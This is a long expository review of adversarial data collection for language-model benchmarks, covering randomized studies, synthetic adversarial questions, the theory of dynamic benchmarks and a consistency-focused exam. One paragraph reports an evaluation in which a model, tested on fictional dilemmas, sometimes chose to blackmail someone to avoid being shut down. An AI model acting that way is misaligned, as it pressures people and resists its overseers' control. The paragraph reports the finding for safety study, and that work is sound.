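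That reasoning is plausible, because developers can't tune a model to examples that don't exist yet. But continuing becomes more expensive as errors get rarer. If a share $v$ of written examples are confirmed errors, writers need on average $1/v$ attempts to produce one. For Wikipedia contexts, this number rose from about 5 in ANLI's first round to 12 in the second and 14 in the third. If $v$ fell to 1%, it would be 100. According to Kiela and colleagues, an ANLI example already cost about $1.00 to write and check, compared with $0.50 for SNLI and $0.64 for MNLI.

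One later experiment continued for 20 rounds, but more rounds don't guarantee better models. A mathematical analysis showed that progress can stall after three rounds.

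## Experiments comparing adversarial with ordinary training data

Training on ANLI raised RoBERTa's accuracy on ANLI much more than on most other tests. The model may have become better at inference in general, but it may also have learned patterns specific to ANLI's writers or benefited from more training data. For example, a model trained on ANLI's many questions about dates and ages can get better at new questions of that kind without improving at anything else.

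A fair comparison needs a second training set that people wrote in the ordinary way, with the same number of examples on the same passages. The writers of both sets should come from the same pool and pass the same checks. Researchers should assign them to the two sets at random, since people who choose to trick a model may write differently. The test should include items that nobody wrote to fool a model, because otherwise the adversarial training set has the advantage of resembling the test.

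### A randomized study of question writers

Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, ran such a comparison with 984 crowdworkers, 741 of whom wrote questions. They randomly assigned the writers to three groups. One group tried to fool BERT, another tried to fool a similar pretrained model called ELECTRA, and the third wrote questions without a model. Each group wrote five questions for each of the same 10,000 passages, which were the first 100 words of Wikipedia articles. The study produced over 150,000 questions, took seven months and cost about $50,000.

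Every writer earned $0.75 for five questions. Those writing adversarial questions earned another $0.15 for each one the model got wrong under the 40% rule used for AdversarialQA, so they could double their pay.

For each passage, the researchers counted how many of the five questions had fooled BERT. If three had, they put three questions about that passage into each of three training sets:

- **Successful questions:** the three that fooled BERT.
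- **Random draw:** three of the five adversarial questions, whether or not they fooled BERT.
- **Ordinary questions:** three of the five questions written without a model.

Each set has about 11,300 training questions. Comparing the random draw with the ordinary questions shows the effect of writers trying to fool a model, and comparing it with the successful questions shows the effect of researchers keeping only the attempts that worked. The second contrast is weaker than it looks, because about two-thirds or more of the random draw must also have fooled BERT, given that the training passages had 3.3 successful questions each on average.

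The table shows RoBERTa's exact-match scores. The older data consists of 23,100 questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries. The last column averages the paper's scores on 12 other datasets, which cover subjects such as trivia, news, biomedicine and school exams.

| Training questions | Written against BiDAF | Written against BERT | Written against RoBERTa | 12 other datasets |
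|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful | 46.3 | 30.2 | 21.9 | 38.0 |
| Random draw | 48.0 | 31.3 | 21.3 | 42.6 |
| Ordinary | 40.0 | 20.0 | 12.8 | 43.9 |
| Older data only | 37.9 | 26.5 | 15.7 | 46.6 |
| Older data and successful | 49.6 | 35.9 | 25.2 | 42.2 |
| Older data and random draw | 50.6 | 35.7 | 24.6 | 47.0 |
| Older data and ordinary | 43.4 | 26.6 | 16.1 | 47.7 |

Training on successful questions instead of ordinary ones improved RoBERTa's scores on the earlier adversarial sets. According to the paper's text, it gained 9.1 points on questions written against RoBERTa, 9.3 on those written against BERT and 6.2 on those written against BiDAF, though the scores in the paper's table imply a gain of 10.2 on the BERT questions. Other models benefited less. BERT gained nothing on the BiDAF questions, and ELECTRA did no better when trained on questions written against it than when trained on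 ordinary ones.

On the 12 other datasets, training on ordinary questions usually worked better. BERT scored significantly higher on nine of the 12 after training on ordinary questions than after training on adversarial ones, often by more than 10 points. The clearest exception is DROP, which is itself an adversarial test because its question writers had to beat a model. RoBERTa scored 34.1 on DROP after training on successful questions and 24.4 after training on ordinary ones. Without DROP, RoBERTa averaged 38.3 after training on successful questions, 43.0 after training on the random draw and 45.7 after training on ordinary questions.

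Most of RoBERTa's drop in score on the other datasets comes from keeping only the questions that fooled the model. RoBERTa scored 1.3 points lower when trained on the random draw than on ordinary questions, and another 4.6 points lower when trained only on the questions that fooled the model. Adding those questions to the older data reduced its average score from 46.6 to 42.2. Kaushik and colleagues suggest that writing questions against a model may matter more than whether the questions fool it.

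Wrong reference answers may explain part of the damage. Other workers checked only about 20% of the questions, and a question with a wrong reference answer will usually count as fooling the model. About 13,600 of the 50,000 questions written against BERT fooled it. If 5% of the 50,000 had wrong reference answers and all of those counted as fooling BERT, they would make up about 18% of the 13,600.

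The writers also asked fewer of the questions that the model answered well. Of 1,130 ordinary questions in the validation set, 148 began with "when", compared with 103 in the random draw and 50 among the successful questions. A model trained on the successful questions therefore gets little practice with dates, which is the effect that Bowman and Dahl warned about. A few workers instead asked about the passage itself, for instance which number is one digit less than the largest number in it, although the instructions forbade this.

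### Twenty rounds on ten passages

Since that study had only one round, it couldn't show whether adversarial data becomes more useful when researchers keep retraining the target. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, ran 20 rounds. To make this affordable, they used only ten paragraphs from Project Gutenberg, a collection of mostly old books, as premises. Crowdworkers wrote hypotheses that a paragraph either did or did not entail, under one of three conditions:

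- **No model:** the worker writes without seeing a model's answers.
- **Fixed model:** the worker tries to fool a RoBERTa model that stays the same for all 20 rounds.
- **Retrained model:** the worker tries to fool a RoBERTa model that the researchers retrain after each round on everything collected so far under this condition.

Each round produced 550 hypotheses per condition, and no worker took part in more than one condition. At least three other people labelled each hypothesis. The researchers kept it if the first three agreed, or if four out of five agreed after two more had labelled it. This left about 7,000 of the 11,000 hypotheses in each condition. The training sets include failed attempts to fool the model, so they are more like the question-answering study's random draw than its set of questions that fooled the model.

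For the final test, eight researchers wrote 1,000 items about the same ten paragraphs without consulting a model. They dropped 21 items because too few crowdworkers chose the intended label. People scored 93.2% on the rest.

RoBERTa trained on ordinary data led for the first four rounds, but its accuracy soon levelled off. After 20 rounds, the model trained on data from the retrained-model condition scored 84.4%. It made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary data, so the latter must have scored about 79%. The model trained on data from the fixed-model condition scored in between, and all three differences were statistically significant. The ordinary training set was slightly larger than the other two, so its size can't explain the lower score.

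The adversarial data also helped ALBERT, a model that the writers had never faced. ALBERT scored 83.1% after training on the ordinary data, 84.6% with the fixed-model data and 85.8% with the retrained-model data. Training on the retrained-model data instead of the ordinary data cut ALBERT's errors by 16% and RoBERTa's by 26%, so part of RoBERTa's gain was probably specific to RoBERTa.

An adversarial example cost about twice as much as an ordinary one. Wallace and colleagues still consider adversarial data better value, because adding ordinary data had stopped helping much. A comparison at equal cost would have needed about 40 rounds of ordinary data, which they didn't collect.

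### More variety and fewer shortcuts

To find out why the adversarial data was more useful, the researchers cut the three sets to the same number of hypotheses and compared them. The table also includes two base rates from the paper's statistics on the full sets.

| | No model | Fixed model | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different pairs of neighbouring words | 23,300 | 24,800 | 25,600 |
| Average length in words | 10.1 | 10.9 | 12.1 |
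| Similarity to the most similar other hypothesis (0–100) | 41.2 | 41.9 | 39.5 |
| Accuracy of a hypothesis-only model | 75.4% | 69.3% | 69.7% |
| Accuracy of always answering "not entailed" | 58.5% | 56.3% | 54.6% |
| Entailed, among hypotheses with over 90% word overlap | 54.2% | 49.2% | 47.3% |
| Entailed, among all hypotheses | 41.5% | 43.7% | 45.4% |

Hypotheses written against the retrained model were more varied, with more word pairs and less similarity to one another. The lower similarity is better evidence of variety, because some of the extra word pairs come from sentences being 20% longer than in the ordinary data. Sentence structure also became more complex over the rounds when the model was retrained, but stayed about the same in the other two conditions.

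The results for shortcuts are mixed. A hypothesis-only model scored 5.7 points lower on the retrained-model data than on the ordinary data, but much of that difference comes from the balance of labels. The model beat always answering "not entailed" by 16.9 points on the ordinary data and by 15.1 on the retrained-model data. The lexical overlap shortcut, which HANS tests, weakened much more. High overlap raised the chance of entailment by 12.7 points in the ordinary data, from 41.5% to 54.2%, but by only 1.9 points in the retrained-model data.

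On both HANS and MNLI, though, the models from all three conditions scored about the same as the starting model, which had trained on none of the new data. The final training sets contained about 700 hypotheses per paragraph, and the expert test used the same ten paragraphs. The experiment therefore shows that adversarial writing can cover a small set of passages more thoroughly, but not that it makes a model better at inference about new ones.

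### How the two results fit together

The two studies agree where their conditions are similar, although they are often cited for opposite conclusions. Kaushik and colleagues collected a single round of data and found that training on ordinary data gave better results on ordinary tests. Ordinary data also gave better results in the early rounds of the 20-round study. Neither study found a general advantage for adversarial data on non-adversarial datasets from other sources.

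Retraining the target model explains only part of the later gain, because writers who faced the fixed model for 20 rounds also produced better training data than those without a model. The number of examples per passage probably matters more. Someone writing one of the first few questions about a passage has plenty of obvious ones to choose from. After hundreds of hypotheses about one paragraph, people writing without a model presumably repeat what others have written, while a model that already handles the obvious cases pushes writers towards new ones. The question-answering study had only about three training questions per passage, so there was little repetition to avoid.

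The studies also checked labels differently. Wallace and colleagues had people confirm every label, and they didn't restrict the training data to examples that fooled the model. The fairest comparison from the earlier study is therefore between its random draw of adversarial questions and its ordinary questions. On held-out ordinary questions collected in the same way, RoBERTa scored 74.4 after training on ordinary questions, 72.5 after training on the random draw and 67.9 after training on only the questions that fooled the model. Adversarial writing was thus at a small disadvantage after one round, which more rounds might well reverse.

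To settle whether adversarial or ordinary data trains better models, researchers would have to run many rounds on thousands of passages, with a control group of writers who aren't trying to fool a model, and then test the trained models on new passages. ANLI and the Dynabench hate speech data had several rounds and broad sources but no control group.

### Adversarial questions written by a model

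Writing adversarial questions by hand is expensive, so Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation*, trained a language model to write them. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Take a passage from Wikipedia.
2. Use a trained model to pick spans that could be answers.
3. Have a text generator called BART write a question for each span. BART has learned from SQuAD and AdversarialQA questions.
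4. Have six question-answering models answer each question. Keep the question if at least five agree with the intended answer. If at least two agree on some other answer, use that one instead. Otherwise discard the question.

The filter removes questions on which no two models agree. The remaining questions mostly imitate the style of adversarial questions and have not been confirmed to fool a model. That may be an advantage, given how badly the questions that did fool a model worked as training data in the randomized study.

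In one comparison, the researchers trained RoBERTa on about 87,600 questions from each of several question generators. The generators had been trained on different human-written questions. The table shows the resulting F1 scores for three of the generators.

| What the generator learned from | SQuAD | Written against BiDAF | Written against BERT | Written against RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 SQuAD questions | 82.6 | 52.1 | 32.3 | 22.3 |
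| 10,000 questions written against BERT | 80.2 | 51.1 | 40.6 | 29.5 |
| 10,000 SQuAD questions and all of AdversarialQA | 84.7 | 58.8 | 44.1 | 28.8 |

A generator trained only on questions written against BERT improved results on the two harder adversarial sets but lowered the SQuAD score by 2.4 points, much as human-written adversarial questions did. The generator trained on both kinds of question did well on all four tests, but it was trained on four times as many questions.

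The researchers trained their final system, a RoBERTa model, on 314,811 generated questions and then on SQuAD and AdversarialQA. It scored higher than a RoBERTa trained only on the human-written questions on nine of the 12 datasets that Kaushik and colleagues had used. The researchers also assigned crowdworkers at random to try to fool different models, and had an expert check the successes. The average crowdworker fooled the final system on 8.8% of their questions, compared with 17.6% for the model trained without generated questions and 20.7% for one trained only on SQuAD.

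This is stronger evidence than a score on a fixed test, because the writers could look for new weaknesses in each model. But the final system had over 300,000 extra training questions, and no model received the same number of generated questions in the ordinary style, so the gain could come partly from quantity. Adding more questions did not always help, since writers fooled a version with another 1.5 million generated questions 12.3% of the time.

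Generated data might also pass on the generator's own shortcuts. *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* (Zhang and Pavlick, 2025) tested this by training Llama 2 models on equal-sized sets of MNLI pairs, pairs written by another Llama 2 model, or generated pairs selected so that lexical overlap always meant entailment. The selected pairs pushed accuracy towards zero on the HANS items where that rule fails. Unselected generated pairs did no consistent damage, although ordinary MNLI pairs usually helped more or hurt less. One reason may be that the generator didn't strengthen the shortcut much. When the hypothesis used only words from the premise, the premise entailed it in 92% of generated pairs and 90% of MNLI pairs.

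In *Learning What to Fail On* (Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues, 2026), a language model wrote NLI examples, and the researchers kept about 6,000 that fooled RoBERTa and whose labels three other models agreed on. Training on a selection of these helped RoBERTa more than training on 685,000 untargeted generated examples. However, the two sets came from different generators, and the starting scores are hard to explain. A RoBERTa trained on SNLI scored 75.0% on ANLI before the additional training, while Nie and colleagues had measured between 22% and 48% on ANLI's three rounds for a RoBERTa trained on both SNLI and MNLI. The result is weak evidence until someone repeats it with matched training sets and the standard ANLI test.

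### Training newer models on their failures

Developers now often train language models by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. In a common method called GRPO, the model answers each problem several times, and training favours the answers that score above the group's average. If all the answers are right, or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from that problem. For a problem that the model solves with probability $p$, the chance that $G$ independent answers include both right and wrong ones is

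$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

If a model answers a problem eight times, the chance of getting both right and wrong answers is 34% when it solves the problem 95% of the time, 57% when it solves it 10% of the time, and only 8% when it solves it 1% of the time. Failures are therefore useful as long as the model sometimes succeeds.

Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025), in *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, trained models on equal numbers of problems from GSM8K. Each training set contained either the 10% of problems that the model failed most often, the easiest 10%, a middle 10% or a random 10%. Qwen3-14B's accuracy on new problems rose by 39.4 points after training on the hardest problems, 34.9 on random ones and 8.3 on the easiest. Across four models, the hardest problems beat the random sample by 1 to 5 points, a much smaller advantage than the paper's title suggests. On a harder competition test, only the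 model trained on the hardest problems improved, from 33.3% to 40.0%, which is one more correct answer out of 15.

Mixing examples based on a model's failures with older data seems to help newer models too. *Logics-STEM* (2026) describes further training on 34,000 problems generated to target a model's failures. Training on these problems mixed with roughly the same amount of existing training data worked about as well as reinforcement learning.

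A driving experiment shows why training sets also need cases where the opposite response is right. In *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*, Luo, Sheng and colleagues (2026) trained a model that plans a car's path from camera images. In simulated scenes, a pedestrian stepped out from behind a parked vehicle. After each round, the researchers measured how often the model failed with different amounts of time to react, then generated more scenes of the kinds it failed on.

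With the same number of training steps, the model avoided a collision 75.1% of the time when the researchers updated the failure rates after every round, 72.3% when they kept the rates from the first round, and about 69% when they ignored failures in choosing scenes. The test had 200 scenes, so chance could explain the difference between 75.1% and 72.3%.

Each training scene had a matching scene without the pedestrian. When the researchers left out the matching scenes, the collision-free rate rose to 94.4%, but the car made only 22% of the normal progress in scenes without a pedestrian, compared with 67% when they were included. The model had learned to brake whether or not anyone was there. This version would still have scored best on a test made only of the model's earlier failures.

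Li, Duarte and Li (2026), in *PeerReveal*, had a small language model write peer reviews that fooled detectors of AI-written text. When they added 8,464 such reviews to the 36,152 regular ones in a detector's training data, its F1 score (averaged over three classes) rose from 70.5% to 82.4%. However, the test reviews came from an automatic search for ways of writing that are difficult for detectors. Like the gains on earlier adversarial questions, this result shows that adversarial training data helps with adversarial test data, but it doesn't show whether that data helps with ordinary reviews.

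The same limit appears when developers train a model to behave better. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* describes 2026 experiments that tested a model on fictional dilemmas, such as whether to blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. Training on good responses to very similar dilemmas reduced bad behaviour on the test from 22% to 15%, and to 3% when the responses also explained the model's values. Training the model to advise users who face dilemmas also reduced it to 3%, with about a twenty-eighth of the text, and gave better results on a broader assessment that resembled neither dataset. The advice data differed from the test-like data in content as well as in similarity to the test, so the experiment doesn't show which difference mattered.

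## Mathematical models of repeated rounds

Running many rounds of adversarial writing on thousands of passages would be very expensive, but researchers can analyse a simplified version of the process mathematically. Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022) did this in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* and proved that models can stop improving after three rounds, even if annotators find every error.

### The simplified process

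Imagine a fixed collection of all the items that matter, each with a correct yes-or-no answer $f(x)$. The distribution $D$ gives the probability of drawing each item. The risk of a classifier $h$ is the probability that it gets a randomly drawn item wrong:

$$R_D(h) = \Pr_{x \sim D}\big[h(x) \neq f(x)\big]$$

The error set of $h$ is the set of items it gets wrong. The theory measures the quality of training by a number $\epsilon$, which here is an error rate, not a limit on image changes. An $\epsilon$-approximate risk minimizer is a training method that always produces a classifier whose risk on the training data is within $\epsilon$ of the lowest possible. If some available classifier gets all of that data right, the method's classifier gets at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of it wrong.

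Each round has three steps:

1. Developers fit a classifier to the current data.
2. Annotators find its whole error set and return items from it, each as often as its probability under $D$ implies.
3. The organizers mix the initial data and the errors from every round so far in equal parts. This mixture is the data for the next round.

At the end, a majority vote of all the classifiers decides the answer for each item. The aim is an error rate far below $\epsilon$, because a classifier with 95% accuracy can still do badly in practice if the 5% it gets wrong includes the cases people care about.

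### Perfect training needs only three rounds

Suppose that $\epsilon$ is zero, but the initial data leaves out some kinds of items, such as sentences with negation. Classifier A can still make mistakes on those items. Annotators find all of A's mistakes and add them to the data. Classifier B fits the new data perfectly, so it repeats none of A's mistakes. Annotators then do the same with B's mistakes, so classifier C repeats none of A's or B's. No two classifiers are wrong on the same item, so at least two of the three are right on every item, and the majority vote is always right.

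The newest classifier alone has no such guarantee. Each classifier with a risk above 5% adds more than 5% of all items to the data, so at most 20 classifiers can have a risk that high, but the newest could be one of them.

### Three rounds with imperfect training

Now let $\epsilon$ be 0.1 and let the initial data match $D$. Classifier A gets at most 10% of items wrong. B trains on a mixture of half initial data and half A's errors. It may get 10% of the mixture wrong, so at most 20% of either half. C trains on three equal parts and may get at most 30% of any part wrong. This limits how many errors each pair can share:

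- A and B share errors on at most 20% of A's 10%, which is 2% of all items.
- A and C share errors on at most 30% of A's 10%, which is 3%.
- B and C share errors on at most 30% of B's 20%, which is 6%.

The vote is wrong only where at least two classifiers are wrong, so on at most 11% of items. In general, the limit is

$$2\epsilon^2 + 3\epsilon^2 + 6\epsilon^2 = 11\epsilon^2$$

Mathematicians call this an error of order $\epsilon^2$, which leaves out the factor of 11. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the limit is 11%, no better than the 10% for A alone. The calculation is too pessimistic because it adds worst cases that can't all happen together. For example, if B gets 20% of the initial data wrong, it can't also get any of A's errors wrong. Accounting for this lowers the limit to $6\epsilon^2$, or 6%. The limit is higher if the initial data differs from $D$.

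More rounds don't necessarily help. For any number of rounds and any mixing proportions, Shirali and colleagues constructed a case in which the vote's error never falls below $\epsilon^2/8$.

### How later rounds forget

For $\epsilon = 0.1$, their construction has 800 equally common items. Each of the first 20 classifiers gets 20 items wrong, namely item 1 and 19 others that no other classifier gets wrong.

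The rules allow this because each new classifier gets at most 5% of any mixture wrong, and the limit is 10%. Its 20 errors are 2.5% of the initial data, and it repeats only item 1 of any earlier classifier's 20 errors, which is 5%. Annotators report item 1 in every round, but it never makes up more than 5% of the data, so training need not correct it. All 20 classifiers get item 1 wrong, so their vote does too. That is one item in 800, or 0.125%, which equals $\epsilon^2/8$.

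The 21st classifier can be an exact copy of the first. Its data has 21 equal parts. The copy gets all of its own old errors wrong, 5% of the other 19 error sets, and 2.5% of the initial data:

$$\frac{1 + 19 \times 0.05 + 0.025}{21} \approx 9.4\%$$

This is within the allowed 10%, so the classifier can repeat 19 mistakes that every classifier since the first had avoided. Each round's errors are now such a small part of the data that a new classifier can get them wrong and stay within the limit. Later rounds can reuse old classifiers indefinitely.

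### A two-level design

Shirali and colleagues also analysed a more complicated process:

1. Run three rounds and let the three classifiers vote.
2. Have annotators find the errors of this vote, add them to the initial data, and run three more rounds.
3. Add the errors of the second vote too, and run a last three rounds.
4. Let the three votes vote.

This solves the problem with the 800 items. The first vote gets only item 1 wrong, so annotators return only that item. Item 1 then makes up more than 10% of the data in all later rounds, so no later classifier can get it wrong. The second and third votes are therefore right about item 1 and outvote the first.

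In general, the two-level design reaches an error of order $\epsilon^3$. Three rounds reduce $\epsilon$ to $\epsilon^2$, but repeating the design on a higher level does not guarantee $\epsilon^4$, because the second and third votes may repeat a share of the first vote's errors that is of order $\epsilon$, not $\epsilon^2$. The table shows the limits from the proofs.

| | Formula | $\epsilon$ = 10% | $\epsilon$ = 1% |
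|---|---|---|---|
| One classifier: error is at most | $\epsilon$ | 10% | 1% |
| Three rounds: error is at most | $11\epsilon^2$ | 11% | 0.11% |
| Any number of rounds: error can stay at | $\epsilon^2/8$ | 0.125% | 0.00125% |
| Two levels: error is at most | $543\epsilon^3$ | 54.3% | 0.054% |
| Two levels: error can stay at | $\epsilon^3/2$ | 0.05% | 0.00005% |

By these formulas, two levels guarantee a lower error than three rounds only if $\epsilon$ is below about 2%. Two levels also require nine rounds of annotation in sequence.

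### Wrong and disputed labels

So far, every item has had a correct answer that a classifier could learn. Suppose instead that a share $\delta$ of the items has random labels, perhaps because people disagree about them. Any classifier then gets half of those items wrong on average.

If $\delta$ is 10% and $\epsilon$ is 1%, the first classifier gets 5% of all items wrong because of random labels and at most 1% for other reasons. At least five-sixths of its errors, or 83%, therefore have random labels. The next round's data is half initial data and half errors, so the share with random labels rises from 10% to about 47%:

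$$\frac{10\% + 83\%}{2} \approx 47\%$$

Selection concentrates faulty labels here for the same reason as in Guo's study of ImageNet pictures that every classifier got wrong. Shirali and colleagues prove that randomly labelled items remain a substantial part of the data for a number of rounds proportional to $\delta/\epsilon$. Their model does not include label checks by other people. Such checks, which ANLI used, remove many but not all doubtful items.

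Noisy labels do less harm on a fixed test than in repeated rounds. *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes a proof by Hardt's group that random labelling mistakes move all the models' scores closer together but, on a large enough test, leave their order unchanged. The damage in repeated rounds comes from selecting items that a model got wrong.

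### Simulations

The proof shows that a bad sequence of classifiers is possible but doesn't show that one is likely. To see what happens in ordinary training, Shirali and colleagues simulated the process with CIFAR-10 pictures and SNLI sentence pairs. They trained a small network on each dataset and kept only the items it classified correctly, so they knew a perfect solution existed. They then trained new networks of the same type, giving misclassified items more weight after each round.

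They repeated this 100 times for CIFAR-10 and 50 times for SNLI. The vote's error levelled off above zero on both datasets. On CIFAR-10, runs that were doing badly tended to keep doing badly.

The researchers also measured how closely each run resembled the theoretical bad case, in which the vote also makes the errors that classifiers share. On CIFAR-10, this resemblance after four rounds predicted the error after 25 rounds moderately well (correlation 0.46), while the vote's error after four rounds hardly predicted it (0.18). On SNLI, the resemblance after six rounds had a correlation of 0.68 with the final error.

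These results suggest that shared errors also hold back ordinary training. But the networks were tiny, and the CIFAR-10 network classified only 73% of its training pictures correctly. The simulations also reused a fixed set of items, so they don't show what happens when people keep writing new kinds of examples.

### Methods that don't stall

A standard technique called boosting combines many imperfect classifiers without getting stuck at a minimum error. In one version, AdaBoost, each new classifier trains on data weighted by how badly the combination so far does on each item:

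$$\text{weight of } x \;\propto\; D(x)\, e^{-h(x) f(x)}$$

Here $f(x)$ is +1 or −1, and $h(x)$ is the weighted sum of the classifiers' votes. If every classifier gets item 1 wrong, its weight keeps growing relative to the others until the next classifier has to get it right. After $t$ rounds, the combination's error is at most

$$e^{-(1-2\epsilon)^2 t/2}$$

With $\epsilon = 0.1$, this is 4.1% after 10 rounds and 0.17% after 20, and it continues towards zero.

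Shirali and colleagues consider this impractical for human annotators, who would have to supply items in proportion to the weights. Calculating the weights requires a sum over all possible items. The researchers also describe a version in which annotators look only for items that the combination gets wrong or barely right. This version also converges, but its guaranteed speed depends on the number of possible items, which is enormous for text.

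Another branch of theory studies learners that never forget a correction. The learner has a list of possible rules, one of which is correct. It proposes a rule, receives one counterexample with the right answer, crosses out every rule that gets this item wrong, and proposes another. *Simple and Fast Algorithms for Interactive Machine Learning with Random Counter-examples* (Bhatia, 2018) shows that if the learner always proposes the rule that agrees most with the majority of the remaining rules, a random counterexample removes at least a quarter of them on average. With a million rules, the learner needs at most about 48 counterexamples on average.

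The number of proposals a learner needs depends on how the counterexamples are chosen. Suppose there are 1,000 possible rules, each of which labels a different item "yes" and all others "no". When the learner proposes a wrong rule, the counterexample can be either the item that rule wrongly labels "yes" or the item that should be labeled "yes", which identifies the correct rule. An opponent who always reveals the wrongly labeled "yes" item can force the learner to make 999 proposals. If the counterexample is chosen at random, the learner finds the correct rule after about two counterexamples on average.

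*Learning from Equivalence Queries, Revisited* (Braverman, Livni and colleagues, 2026) extends this result to any method of choosing counterexamples that would work the same way if the proposed and correct rules were swapped. The expected number of rounds is then proportional to the list's Littlestone dimension. This dimension is the largest number of items, each chosen after seeing the earlier answers, for which every combination of answers fits some rule on the list. The 1,000 rules above have a Littlestone dimension of 1.

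These learners resemble the case of perfect training, which suggests that stalling comes from imperfect training rather than from repeated rounds. But the results assume a finite list that contains the correct rule. For infinite lists, *Applications of Littlestone dimension to query learning and to compression* (2023) shows that no limit on the expected number of counterexamples holds for every possible correct rule. Nobody can list the rules that a language model might learn and eliminate the wrong ones, so the numbers don't apply to Dynabench.

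### Does the theory contradict the gains over 20 rounds?

In the 20-round experiment, Wallace and colleagues found that adversarial data became more useful than ordinary data after the early rounds. This doesn't contradict the theory, whose lower limit on the error is tiny. Their final model got 15.6% of the test items wrong. If $\epsilon$ is about that large, the error can stall at

$$\frac{0.156^2}{8} \approx 0.3\%$$

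which leaves a lot of room for improvement. Wallace and colleagues also retrained a single model on all the data instead of letting 20 models vote, and they compared it with a model trained on ordinary data, not with their own third round.

They stopped after 20 rounds because accuracy on held-out examples was beginning to level off. The theory explains this poorly, because the error was still far above 0.3%. Shirali and colleagues write that their results offer "a causal explanation for observed bottlenecks in empirical work", but the proofs and simulations do not establish what caused the bottlenecks in experiments with human writers.

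The theory also assumes that $\epsilon$ stays the same. In practice, developers switch to better models, as they did after ANLI's first round, and each round adds data. Both can reduce $\epsilon$, and halving it reduces the lower limit to a quarter of its previous value.

Real annotators don't find every error. *Improving Adversarial Data Collection by Supporting Annotators* (2024) describes a German hate speech dataset for which annotators fooled the model with 41.3% of their examples in the first round and 31.3% of those they wrote on Dynabench in the fourth. They presumably found the kinds of errors they could think of, not a random sample. Shirali and colleagues argue that assuming perfect annotators makes their negative result stronger. This is true if real annotators only miss some errors, but not necessarily if they also concentrate on errors that keep coming back. In the example with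 800 items, annotators who reported item 1 more often than the other items could raise its share of the data above 10%, and the next classifier would have to learn it.

Testing each new model on the examples from all earlier rounds would reveal forgetting. The English hate speech project on Dynabench showed no sign of forgetting, but it had only four rounds, and in the example with 800 items the first classifier's mistakes don't return until much later.

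## Repeated trials of current models on elementary tasks

In the theory of Shirali and colleagues, a classifier always gives the same answer to the same item. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model can answer a question correctly on one run and incorrectly on the next. A single accuracy figure can't distinguish a model that always gets the same 95 of 100 questions right from one that gets each question right 95% of the time. Asking several times and taking the most common answer helps with the second model but not the first.

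Leading models can nearly always solve elementary tasks on some attempt, so Kelly and colleagues designed Humanity's First Exam to measure how often a model solves a task on every attempt. They argue that people can use models in automated work only if they trust the models not to fail. Google released the test on 24 November 2026, as Kelly announced in *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* (2026). Measuring consistency is also useful for harder tasks. In Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026), a test on scientific images with three runs per task, models solved similar numbers of tasks at least once but differed much more in how many they solved in all three runs.

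### How Google DeepMind built the exam

1. In May and June 2026, the researchers wrote new questions, called seeds, on skills such as counting objects, reordering letters and following arrows. They kept a seed only if at least one of five models got it wrong in at least one of four runs. Reviewers also had to judge that the task was easy to explain, that people could solve it without special knowledge, and that a leading model's failure on it would look absurd. This left 321 seeds.
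2. They wrote four variants of each seed with different names, wording or pictures but the same underlying task. Each variant also had to cause at least one error, this time among seven models. They completed 315 of these families.
3. Four people tried each seed without tools, and the researchers dropped the 64 families whose seed fewer than three of them solved.
4. An audit removed another 115 families for problems such as unclear wording, wrong reference answers or variants that changed the task.
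5. The researchers removed one variant from each remaining family. They chose a doubtful one if there was one, and otherwise the one that models found easiest.

The result is 136 families, each with one seed prompt and three variants. Of the 544 prompts, 316 include an image. In one family, the images show words in coloured letters. One prompt asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign, and another asks for the colours of all the vowels in a phrase.

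The requirement that a model fail is easy to meet. Five models with four runs each give 20 answers. If each answer has an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance of at least one error is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%. The audit was much stricter and rejected nearly half of the families that had passed the human check.

### What the measures mean

Each of 18 models answered every prompt six times, without tools, and another model graded the answers. Kelly and colleagues report several measures:

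| Measure | What it estimates |
|---|---|
| pass@1 | The chance that a single run is right |
| pass@4 | The chance that at least one of four runs on a prompt is right |
| pass^4 | The chance that all four runs on a prompt are right |
| Family pass^4 | The chance that all 16 runs are right, with four runs on each prompt in a family |

If $c$ of the six runs on a prompt are right, then

$$\text{pass@1} = \frac{c}{6}, \qquad \text{pass@4} = 1 - \frac{\binom{6-c}{4}}{\binom{6}{4}}, \qquad \text{pass\textasciicircum 4} = \frac{\binom{c}{4}}{\binom{6}{4}}$$

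Family pass^4 is the product of the four prompts' pass^4 values.

Suppose a model fails one of its six runs. Of the 15 ways to choose four runs from six, only five leave out the failed run, so pass^4 falls from 1 to 5/15, or 1/3, while pass@1 falls only to 5/6. A second failure reduces pass^4 to 1/15, and a third reduces it to zero. Family pass^4 has the same values if the model makes no errors on the family's other three prompts.

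### Errors on the same few prompts

The table shows six of the 18 models, each at its highest tested level of reasoning effort. The last column gives the family pass^4 each model would have if its errors were independent and equally likely on every prompt.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 | Family pass^4 | Family pass^4 with independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% | 70% |
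| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 98.4% | 95.8% | 86.9% | 65% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 97.9% | 95.6% | 85.8% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% | 23% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% | 0.2% |

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is 4.4 points ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on a single run and 18.7 points ahead on family pass^4, which requires 16 successes. That requirement magnifies differences in accuracy, so the larger gap doesn't by itself show that Claude Fable 5.2 is more erratic.

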